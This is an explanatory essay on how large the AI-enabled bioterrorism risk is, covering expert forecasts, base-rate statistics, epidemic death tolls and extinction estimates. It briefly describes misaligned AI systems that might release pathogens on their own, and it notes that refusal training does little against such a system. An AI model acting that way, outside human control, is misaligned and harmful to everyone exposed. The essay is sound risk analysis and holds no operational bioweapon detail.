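# How large is the bioterrorism risk from AI, and what does a proportional increase in it mean?

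## What is meant by bioterrorism risk, and what would make it large?

Bioterrorism is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism or a biological toxin to kill or frighten people, by someone not acting for a government. It has been rare. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. The worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that it could increase the number of capable attackers. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain technical material and help find out why an experiment failed. Most people who want to cause mass death do not know enough biology to do it, and AI might give them some of the knowledge they lack.

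The added risk can sound very different depending on the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) said that human-caused pandemics could be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago".

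The division is correct, since 1.5 is five times 0.3. But the chance of getting through 2028 without such an epidemic falls only from 99.7% to 98.5%, which sounds like very little. The experts also compared two forecasts for the same future year, one of them on the assumption that AI had passed a test, whereas TIME presented this as a comparison between 2025 and 2024. To judge whether the change is large, we need to know which events count, how bad they are, and what to compare them with.

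### Which events count

In *Origins of COVID-19*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Koblentz (2024) classes serious outbreaks as natural, accidental or deliberate. Natural spillover from animals has produced five viral pandemics in the past hundred years. Laboratory accidents caused the last known cases of smallpox (1978) and SARS (2004), and Koblentz thinks a faulty vaccine or a vaccine trial probably started the 1977 influenza pandemic. Either a terrorist group or a government can release a pathogen deliberately, and the US government holds that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive biological weapons programmes. Bioterrorism covers only deliberate acts by people outside government.

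The Forecasting Research Institute's question is about a "human-caused epidemic". Read plainly, that phrase is broader than bioterrorism, because it also includes an epidemic caused by a laboratory leak or a release by a state.

Some real outbreaks are hard to classify. Koblentz judges that COVID-19 most likely came from animals, but he cannot rule out a laboratory origin. He describes attribution as a spectrum from near-certainty that a source was responsible to near-certainty that it was not. A count of past human-caused epidemics therefore depends partly on how unsettled cases are classified, and someone checking today's forecasts in 2029 could face the same problem.

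The other main estimate of AI's effect, Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), covers a much narrower category, the lone attacker. Righetti defines this as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The definition includes Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", but not the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five of its members worked on its weapons. Lone attackers are one part of his larger table of actors, which ranges from untrained individuals to world-class teams with probable state backing. His estimate also excludes accidents and blackmail. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. He therefore suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given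 capability.

These distinctions also matter for policy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends assessing each actor and scenario separately, since a safeguard that stops an amateur may not stop a trained team. It also stresses that people, even non-experts, can cause biological harm without AI. Any estimate of AI's contribution has to start from that existing risk.

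### People who misuse AI, and AI systems that act themselves

A person who carries out a biological attack with a chatbot's help is a different danger from an AI system that uses a pathogen against people without any human attacker wanting it to. The same knowledge of biology could serve both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers biological risks in its part on malicious use, and loss of control over AI systems in a separate part on malfunctions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, groups the routes to mass harm together but names three causes: malicious people, misaligned AI systems (ones whose goals differ from what humans intended), and plain system failure.

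Bioterrorism means misuse by people, and its risk requires a different kind of estimate from the risk of an AI system acting on its own. An estimate of misuse starts with how many people would try and how many of those could succeed. Few people want to carry out a biological attack, which lowers the estimate. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily make a person want to use a biological weapon. For an AI system acting on its own, there are no would-be attackers to count, so the estimate depends on whether developers lose control of a system and what it would then do. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can hinder a human attacker, but it offers little protection from a system that has stopped following requests.

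Forecasts of human extinction from AI in general are often confused with estimates of bioterrorism risk. Such a forecast may include pathogens among the possible means, but it provides almost no information about the risk from terrorists.

### A scale of severity

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, while an event that killed everyone would mean more than eight billion deaths. Forecasters have used several thresholds between these two death tolls.

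| Outcome | Threshold | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with few deaths | Fewer than 10,000 deaths | The anthrax letters of 2001 |
| Epidemic attack, lower threshold | More than 10,000 deaths | The swine flu of 2009 passed this size |
| Epidemic attack, higher threshold | More than 100,000 deaths | COVID-19 passed this size |
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years | Perhaps nothing in recorded history |
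| Extinction | Everyone, or all but a few thousand | Nothing |

An epidemic attack is the deliberate release of a pathogen that then spreads from person to person. Righetti's threshold is 10,000 excess deaths within three years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's is 100,000. The two highest thresholds come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) estimated threats to humanity. The tournament asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least a tenth of humanity, as Karger, who worked on it, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The blog post *the extinction tournament* notes that even the lower threshold is demanding, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's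 people, but over decades rather than within five years. The tournament counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction.

Extinction-level risk is the probability that an event kills everyone, or kills so many people that humanity does not recover. In the second case, millions might survive but never rebuild. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe as human extinction, and rejects that definition. A global catastrophe, by contrast, leaves survivors who can recover.

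A probability means very little without a stated threshold for the number of deaths. Every epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths also has more than 10,000, so the probability can only fall or stay level as the threshold rises. Forecasters disagree about how fast it falls. For engineered pathogens, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the superforecasters' median dropped from 0.8% for a global catastrophe to 0.01% for extinction, while the biorisk experts' median dropped only from 3% to 1%. The threshold can also change which group is more worried. The same experts expected more uses of biological weapons with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000.

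Sources use "catastrophic" for very different amounts of harm. In the tournament it meant some 800 million deaths. In the survey of 272 experts it meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, according to Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a news report in Arabic. In *Here's how we're all going to die*, the commentator Noah Smith gives off-the-cuff estimates of about a 10% chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism brings down civilisation and about a 30% chance that it causes world-changing destruction. He gives no time period for either, so they can't be compared with a yearly figure.

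### Measuring an increase

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the usual form of the calculation:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt gets through every stage, and H the average number of deaths from a success. P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at all earlier stages. If AI doubles the chance at one stage and changes nothing else, the whole risk doubles. But if 80% of attempts already succeed at a stage, AI can raise that chance by at most a quarter. AI also has less effect on stages that depend on physical work, although the paper predicts that automation will erode some of those barriers. The paper gives no values of N or H for biology, so its formula shows how to build an estimate but doesn't produce a number of deaths.

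AI companies mostly test for uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools such as the internet. These tests help estimate P, but not how many people will try or how many would die. Marginal risk is a narrower concept, the risk that one model or release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If an equally capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) is already available, the next release may add almost nothing, even if AI as a whole has added a great deal.

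An invented example can illustrate the remaining terms. In this example, the probability of an epidemic attack with more than 10,000 deaths is 0.1% a year without a certain AI capability and 0.5% with it. Four in five such attacks would kill 25,000 people, and one in five would kill 900,000.

The baseline risk, meaning the risk without the AI capability in question, is 0.1% a year. The relative increase is the risk with AI (0.5%) divided by the baseline, so it is fivefold. The absolute increase is the risk with AI minus the baseline, or 0.4 percentage points. Expected deaths are the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added together. An attack kills 200,000 people on average (four-fifths of 25,000 plus one-fifth of 900,000), so expected deaths rise from 200 a year to 1,000, an absolute increase of 800.

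A multiple on its own is compatible with nearly any number of deaths, because the number also depends on the baseline. If the probability rose fivefold from one in a million to five in a million, expected deaths would rise from 0.2 a year to 1. If it rose fivefold from 10% to 50%, they would rise from 20,000 a year to 100,000.

Expected deaths can also mislead, because no year in the example has 1,000 deaths. In 99.5% of years nobody dies in such an attack, and the median year has zero deaths with or without AI. The median attack kills 25,000 people and the mean is 200,000, because the rare large attack accounts for 90% of the expected deaths. Harms are called heavy-tailed when a few very large events pull the mean far above the median in this way. Someone who plans around the typical attack will miss most of the expected harm.

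The experts' 0.3% is a different kind of median, the middle answer among people rather than the middle outcome among events. Suppose the invented baseline came from five forecasters who answered 0.02%, 0.08%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%. Their median is 0.1% and their mean is 0.5%, so the choice of average alone changes the baseline fivefold, as much as the AI capability did. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, which is usually desirable unless that answer is right.

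### Large compared with what?

People who call this risk large or small have at least four yardsticks in mind, and they often don't say which.

One comparison is with other causes of death. The Forecasting Research Institute's question counts only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so a 0.3% chance implies at least 300 expected deaths for 2028, and a 1.5% chance implies at least 1,500. Those minimums are far below the death toll of any major disease. Expected deaths could be much higher, depending on how far above 100,000 the toll of such an epidemic might be.

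Official limits on tolerable risk are another benchmark. Governments and companies sometimes state in advance what level of harm or likelihood calls for action. Righetti compares his results with the UK's National Risk Register and with the $100 billion that OpenAI uses to define "severe harm". Such a limit needs both a severity and a probability, but many don't specify both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% on this criterion because the developer's threshold for biological weapons described what a model could do without attaching a probability.

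A third comparison is with other risks from AI, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. It matters most to someone with limited money or attention who has to decide which risk to address first. Bioterrorism could be a lower priority among AI risks even if it is a large risk by the standards of public health, or the top priority even if it is a small one.

The last measure is the survival of humanity. Greaves notes that only humans have a realistic prospect of settling parts of the universe beyond Earth, and she finds it plausible that our extinction would therefore be a far greater loss than that of another species. A reader who cares chiefly about that loss needs to know both the yearly probability of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths and the fraction of such epidemics that humanity would not recover from. In the invented example that fraction is zero, so the fivefold increase does not change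 the risk of extinction.

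## What does the record of attacks and epidemics say about the risk without AI?

Terrorists have carried out few biological attacks and killed very few people with them, while natural epidemics have killed tens of millions. We need both histories to estimate the baseline risk, here the yearly probability of an epidemic attack without help from AI. Past attacks give some idea of how often people try and how far they get, and past epidemics of how many people might die if an attack did spread.

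### The known attacks

*How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks* traces the history of biological attacks back to antiquity and includes one from 1984, when the Rajneeshees, a religious cult that had settled in Oregon, contaminated food in restaurants and grocery stores to influence a local election. About 750 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

Aum Shinrikyo had far more violent aims. It tried and failed to develop biological weapons in the early 1990s, and nobody is known to have died from the attempt. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a chemical weapon and killed 14 people, according to Transformer. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, a series based on interviews with laboratory practitioners, counts the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

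Longer lists of attacks exist, but they add almost no deaths. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 risk assessment that found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. Only the anthrax letters killed anyone. The same assessment listed 24 "biocrimes" between 1990 and 2015, with one death. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, while *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* counts 123 events from 1990 to 2020. These totals differ nearly fourfold even though the periods overlap, so any rate of attacks depends heavily on what the compiler counts as an attack.

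Armies have a longer history of trying to spread disease. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst proposed giving infected blankets to Native Americans. About a hundred people died of disease in the Ohio Country that year, and Transformer notes that nobody knows how many of those deaths came from his plan rather than from outbreaks already under way. The case shows that a deliberate release can be hard to tell from a natural outbreak, though it is not bioterrorism because Amherst was acting for a government.

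As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic.

### How little a record of zero proves

A 50-year record is too short to show that the risk is tiny, because an event that might happen once in several centuries would usually be absent from it.

Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of death from a new operation that has not yet killed a patient. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the "rule of three" for such cases. If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, provided n is above 30. If each of the past 50 years counts as one trial, the limit is 3/50, or 6% a year.

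If the yearly probability of an event is p, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, that value is very close to 3/n, which is where the 3 comes from.

So 6% is the highest yearly probability that the record leaves reasonably plausible, not a best guess. Statisticians often make a best guess with Bayesian methods, which start from a "prior", a spread of belief over the possible values before anyone looks at the data. One standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, has the same effect as adding half an event and half a non-event to the record, which gives an estimate of 0.5 divided by 51, or about 1% a year.

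The half event in the numerator of that 1% comes entirely from the prior, not from the historical record. Another common prior, which adds one event and one non-event, gives 1/52, or about 2%. Someone who began with good reasons to think an epidemic attack extremely difficult would get a far lower estimate.

It helps to turn the question round and ask how surprising the past 50 years would be at different levels of risk.

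| Yearly probability of an epidemic attack | Chance of 50 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% |
| 0.15% | 93% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 3% | 22% |
| 6% | 5% |

The second row is Righetti's baseline for lone attackers. Fifty years without an attack is the likely result at that level, at a level 15 times lower, and even at 1% a year. Such a record is only about 1.6 times as likely at 0.01% a year as at 1% (99.5% divided by 61%), although the second risk is a hundred times the first. It would take 2,000 years without an attack to bring the upper limit down to 0.15%.

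The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the annual risk at 1.5% for 2028 with more capable AI. At that rate, the chance of a decade without an event is still 86%, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the experts had been wrong.

Another problem with the 6% limit is that the rule treats all 50 years as repetitions of the same trial, but biotechnology in 1976 was very different from biotechnology today. If only the past ten years resemble present conditions, the exact 95% limit rises to 26%. On the other hand, the rule is pessimistic by design, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. An analyst who multiplied the upper limits for each stage of an attack would get a result much more cautious than a true 95% limit.

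Counting attempts instead of years does not give a reliable limit on the risk, because most of the recorded cases could never have become epidemics. Many of the listed incidents were hoaxes, and the anthrax letters used an agent that does not pass from person to person. If every case counted as a trial, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 9% per attack from 33 attacks with no epidemic, or 2.4% per event from 123 events.

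### The sceptical reading

Sceptics also point to the number of people who could have attempted a biological attack. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks have remained extremely rare. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it, and his answer was that most people don't want to commit it.

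Olvera adds that contagious diseases make bad weapons, even for people who want to kill. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and it may infect the attacker's own side. Bombs and guns are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. On this view, someone with a political aim and a limited budget will nearly always choose something else. AI may not change that choice, because it can also help people plan other kinds of attack.

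Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientifically trained members and a wish to kill on a large scale, yet its biological weapons programme failed.

These points are good evidence that attacks will be uncommon under present conditions, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the necessary skill became easier to obtain. That depends on whether attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out or because few people can, and the experts disagree enormously about how many can.

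Olvera asked Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, and Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, how many people in the United States have the training and resources to misuse a viral genome. Sharkey started with roughly 100,000 people in academic biology, removed those without the relevant skills or equipment, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. He thought that including the private sector could multiply that figure by 1.5 to 3. Montague started with a larger group of 400,000 to 700,000 but applied stricter filters and arrived at 40 to 70. Much of the gap came from different views of how difficult the work is and whether colleagues would notice it.

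How much we can infer from the absence of such epidemics depends on how many people could have caused one. If 10,000 people have been capable of it for the past 25 years, that is 250,000 person-years without an epidemic. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the chance that a capable person causes one in a given year is then about 1 in 83,000, which would be fairly strong evidence that capable people almost never do this. If there have been only 50 capable people, the record shrinks to 1,250 person-years and the limit rises to about 1 in 400.

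If Sharkey's numbers are right, many people have been capable of an attack, and the scarcity of attacks is reassuring evidence that few of them wanted to carry one out. Montague's numbers imply that few people have been capable, so the scarcity is reassuring about how difficult an attack is, but we have learned very little about what a larger capable group would do. A sceptic who says that almost nobody is capable therefore can't also cite the record as proof that almost nobody is willing.

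Even the larger group may be a poor sample. People who finish a biology doctorate have spent years in supervised institutions and usually have careers to lose, so they might behave differently from people who acquired similar abilities without that training. To account for this, Righetti's model estimates separately for each type of person how many could attack and what share would try.

The failures are hard to interpret too. Batalis, the CSET researcher, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which she thinks makes it hard to say whether the barrier is a lack of knowledge or something else. A low death toll also doesn't always mean that an attack failed. The Rajneeshees were trying to influence an election and didn't need to kill anyone.

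### Kaufman's argument that the worst attackers are missing from the record

Jeff Kaufman, who works on reducing the risk of engineered pandemics, argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. He notes that the deadliest attack of any kind in his comparison, that of September 11, 2001, killed about 3,000 people, far more than any biological attack by an individual or small group. But he thinks we are heading for a future in which such a group could kill everyone. The title uses a statistical term for cases that differ in kind from the data used to make a prediction.

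Kaufman argues that technology keeps reducing the knowledge, talent and money someone would need to cause a global catastrophe, and that this changes who would want to attack. Most terrorists use violence for political ends. Kaufman worries about people who believe the world would be better without humans, perhaps because they want to end all suffering or because of the harm we do to animals. Such a person could see an attack that killed thousands as pure cruelty, since it would cause suffering without bringing the goal any closer. They would have no reason to act until killing everyone became feasible.

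If Kaufman is right, these people would not appear in any list of past attacks, because they would have done nothing while they couldn't succeed.

Kaufman's argument is a good reply to Olvera's point that diseases make bad weapons. A disease that nobody can aim or call back is useless to a group with territory to defend or supporters to protect, but that lack of control is no drawback to someone who wants no survivors. The weighing of drawbacks against benefits that explains the low number of attacks so far applies to attackers with ordinary aims, not to the ones Kaufman describes. Olvera herself acknowledges that new kinds of attackers could emerge and that automated laboratories could reduce the skill required.

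This argument predicts an empty record, but the empty record doesn't support it, because history would look the same whether a thousand such people were waiting for the means or none were. Kaufman says the belief is uncommon but "not that rare", and he expects some of those who hold it to be capable and careful enough to work in secret for years. He doesn't give a number. An attacker would need to hold the belief, be willing and able to act on it, and have the patience to continue for a long time without being stopped or changing their mind. Each one might rule out most of the people who met the previous one, and we have no good data on any of these requirements.

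The closest test case is Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic cult that tried to develop biological weapons. It shows that a group can have both extreme motives and an interest in biology. But its biological weapons failed, and it killed people with what it had rather than waiting for a weapon that could end the world. If other groups with extreme aims behave the same way, we should expect some smaller attacks before a very large one.

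The argument also depends on whether a deliberate epidemic could kill everyone, which is a separate biological question. A weaker version doesn't require extinction to be possible. If cheaper technology brings in attackers who want to kill far more people than earlier ones did, past death tolls will understate future ones. That seems right to me about the limits of the evidence, but it doesn't give a probability. Getting one would require estimating the number of attackers and their chance of success by other means.

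### The toll of natural epidemics

The record of natural epidemics is much richer. Marani, Katul and colleagues assembled data on 476 epidemics since 1600 in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They measured each epidemic's intensity in deaths per thousand people in the world per year, and found that a single curve described the distribution of intensities over four centuries. They fitted the curve only to epidemics before 1946 so that modern medicine would not distort it. They then used the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019 to estimate how often an epidemic of a given intensity should occur now.

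The curve has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71, so when intensity rises tenfold, the probability of an epidemic at least that intense falls only about fivefold. For example, if epidemics killing at least a million people a year came once in 50 years, those killing at least ten million would come about once in 250 years. They would be ten times as deadly and a fifth as frequent, so they would add about twice as much to the average yearly toll. Another tenfold increase in intensity would double the contribution again.

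If the tail exponent of the distribution of epidemic sizes is below 1, the average keeps rising as larger epidemics are included, and the only certain limit is the size of the human population. The average therefore depends mostly on the largest epidemics, for which there are the fewest examples.

Marani and colleagues give probabilities but no average death toll. Their original article estimated that an epidemic of COVID-19's intensity occurs once in 59 years, but the journal later published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used the corrected work in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2023) and estimated that such an epidemic occurs once in 105 years.

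To work out how much the world should spend on vaccine capacity, Glennerster and colleagues valued the expected loss of life at $519 billion a year. They started from $1.3 million per life and multiplied by 1.67 to allow for the value placed on a life growing with incomes. Dividing the $519 billion by both numbers gives about 240,000 expected deaths a year.

To get this result, they had to assume a maximum intensity for epidemics. They used the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, and then tried other maximums. The first four rows below show their results converted into deaths in the same way.

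| Method | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Glennerster and colleagues, cap halved | about 160,000 |
| Glennerster and colleagues, main estimate | about 240,000 |
| Glennerster and colleagues, cap doubled | about 300,000 |
| Glennerster and colleagues, no cap below extinction | about 590,000 |
| Average of recorded deaths, 1900 to 2023 | 2.36 million |

Removing the cap more than doubles the toll, and all of the increase comes from epidemics worse than any in the data.

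The last row comes from a cruder method, dividing total deaths by the number of years. With COVID-19 added to the dataset and an allowance for unrecorded deaths, epidemics from 1900 to 2023 killed an average of 0.0287% of humanity a year. At the 2025 population, that is 2.36 million people a year.

This is ten times the main estimate of Glennerster and colleagues, partly because they assume that epidemics will keep arriving at the rate of the past 20 years, which they describe as historically low. Their measure of intensity probably matters as well. It puts COVID-19 at 0.32 deaths per thousand people a year, or about 2.5 million deaths, whereas the same paper lists 21.3 million for the whole pandemic. If the model counts only one year of a long pandemic, their estimate of 240,000 is too low.

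Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated outbreaks instead of fitting a curve to historical data in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023). They put the yearly probability of an event with COVID-19's death toll at 2 to 3%, and they reject calling it a once-in-a-century risk. They estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, which is close to the simple historical average.

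That agreement is less reliable than it looks, because the historical average depends heavily on the 1918 influenza. On the usual estimate of 32 million deaths, that pandemic accounts for roughly half the average. Other estimates run from 20 million to 100 million, and using the highest would roughly double the average. The starting date affects it even more. Counting from 1500 instead of 1900 raises the average about eightfold, to some 19 million deaths a year at today's population, mainly because of the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Those diseases reached peoples who had never been exposed to them, which could not happen again in the same way.

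None of these figures represents a normal year. Of the 20 recent years that Glennerster and colleagues used, 13 had no epidemic large enough to appear in the data.

A deliberate epidemic may not follow the natural pattern, because an attacker might release something that dies out quickly or look for something worse than nature tends to produce. But if the harm from attacks is even roughly as heavy-tailed as the harm from epidemics, the average of past attacks is nearly useless as a forecast. Five deaths between 1972 and 2014 average about one every nine years. A single attack that killed a million people would raise the average over half a century to 20,000 a year.

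## Could a deliberate epidemic cause human extinction?

No epidemic has come close to killing everyone, so nobody can calculate a rate of extinction from the historical record. People have instead relied on personal judgement, surveys and extrapolation. Their estimates of the chance that an engineered pandemic ends humanity within about a century range from 1 in 30 to roughly 1 in 600,000.

### Where the estimates come from

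The best-known estimate is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years at 1 in 30, and from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. Both figures include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes them as personal estimates and quotes Ord's warning that they are only meant to show the right order of magnitude. An engineered pandemic could also begin with a laboratory accident or a government's weapon, so 1 in 30 is not an estimate of the risk from terrorism alone.

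In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated this risk in three ways. The first used the results of an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Nobody had checked beforehand whether the participants were good at judging probabilities.

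Their second method started from a US risk assessment of research on dangerous pathogens, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then quadrupled it to cover the whole world, assuming that a quarter of the research is American. That gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, which gives a yearly extinction risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million. They call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and if the true fraction were 1 in 100, the risk would be a hundred times higher.

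The third method extrapolates from past violence. Earlier researchers found that casualties from terrorism follow a power law, the kind of curve Marani and colleagues fitted to natural epidemics. For attacks with chemical and biological weapons the exponent is about 0.5, so an attack ten times as large is about a third as likely. The chance that any one attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5 billion to the power of −0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of that size leads to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

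This is a very long extrapolation. An exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would make the terrorism figure nine times higher, and 0.6 would make it nine times lower. The curve also has no upper limit on deaths, so it implies that an attack that kills 50 billion people is about a third as likely as one that kills 5 billion, although only about 8 billion people are alive. The casualties used for the curve seem to include injuries, because the paper gives Aum Shinrikyo's attacks as an example of more than 1,000 casualties, and most of those people survived.

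The table puts the main estimates side by side, with the yearly figures multiplied by 100 to cover a century.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | To 2100 | 2% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research accidents and misuse | Existential catastrophe | A century | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Existential catastrophe | A century | 0.014% |
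| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, biological warfare | Existential catastrophe | A century | 0.005% |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction or permanent collapse from an engineered pandemic | To about 2120 | 3.3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left after an engineered pathogen | To 2100 | 0.01% |
| Tournament biorisk experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left after an engineered pathogen | To 2100 | 1% |

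The three figures of 1% or more all come from people who were already interested in existential risk. They may know the subject better than others, or the subject may attract people inclined to worry about it. The low figures come from superforecasters and from extrapolation based on past attacks. Such extrapolation leaves out future technology, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge, and they call technological development the primary source of future risk.

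They also argue that uncertainty about a very small probability should usually raise our estimate of it. Suppose we are 99% sure of a method that puts the risk at one in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that the method is badly wrong and the risk is one in a thousand. Our overall estimate should then be about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the chance that the method is wrong. This is a good reason to distrust extremely low estimates, but it doesn't show how much higher they should be, since the 1% and the one in a thousand are guesses too.

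### How the tournament's forecasters differed

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the most useful of these sources because the same people gave forecasts for several levels of harm. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the following medians for engineered pathogens.

| An engineered pathogen, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
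| Kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

From the first row to the second, the superforecasters' probability falls fivefold and the experts' falls a little over threefold, so the two groups differ little on this step. From the second row to the third, the superforecasters' probability falls 80-fold and the experts' falls only threefold. The experts' probability of extinction is 100 times the superforecasters'. Less than a factor of four of that gap comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, and the remaining factor of about 27 comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction.

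The superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 in 80 engineered catastrophes would end in extinction, while the experts' medians imply 1 in 3. Each figure is a ratio of two medians, which may come from different forecasters, so perhaps no single forecaster held either view.

For natural pathogens, the experts gave a 0.85% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of extinction. That ratio of 85 to 1 is close to the superforecasters' ratio for engineered pathogens. The experts therefore thought a catastrophe was about 28 times more likely to end in extinction if the pathogen was engineered, not that catastrophes in general tend to end in extinction. The superforecasters' ratio for natural pathogens was about 560 to 1, so they also thought engineering made a catastrophe more likely to end in extinction, but only by a factor of seven.

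The death toll hardly describes the difference between a global catastrophe and extinction. A disease that killed 10% of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people. One that killed 99% would leave about 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%. Yet extinction would kill only ten times as many people as the smallest global catastrophe. On the terrorism curve, an event with ten times the deaths is about a third as likely, which happens to match the experts' ratio. That ratio would be reasonable if the last survivors were no harder to kill than everyone before them, but the superforecasters' ratio makes sense if they are much harder to kill.

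These estimates define the outcome differently. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* also lists a 2021 forecast of 0.17% from the forecasting site Metaculus, but for a fall of more than 95% in the world's population, which could leave 400 million people alive. Ord's figure includes permanent collapse and covers about 20 more years than the tournament's. Those two differences could explain some of the threefold gap between Ord and the tournament's experts, but they can't explain the more than 300-fold gap between Ord and the superforecasters.

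Nobody outside the tournament knows the forecasters' reasons. The organisers worried that written arguments about extinction could give people dangerous ideas, so they asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without asking for explanations. Participants did exchange arguments about the 1% question, which was part of the main tournament. Teams disagreed about how hard it would be to create a lethal enough virus and whether anyone who had one would use it successfully.

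### Which group to believe

The experts' 1% estimate comes from very few people. Fourteen biorisk experts took the first survey and seven took the last. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students, and the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. The sample wasn't random, and the post on the results warns against treating it as representative. Even a random sample of seven would tell us little, because a 95% confidence interval for the wider profession's median answer would have to stretch from the lowest answer in the sample to the highest.

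The experts' forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no biological attacks that kill at least 100,000 people by 2050, whether by states or by anyone else. Yet the experts gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen kills 10% of humanity by 2100. They may have expected most of the danger after 2050, or from accidents. The post suggests two other explanations. Some experts may not have connected their overall estimates to specific ways a catastrophe could happen, or they may have been thinking of a pathogen released by an AI system, which the questions about attackers didn't clearly cover.

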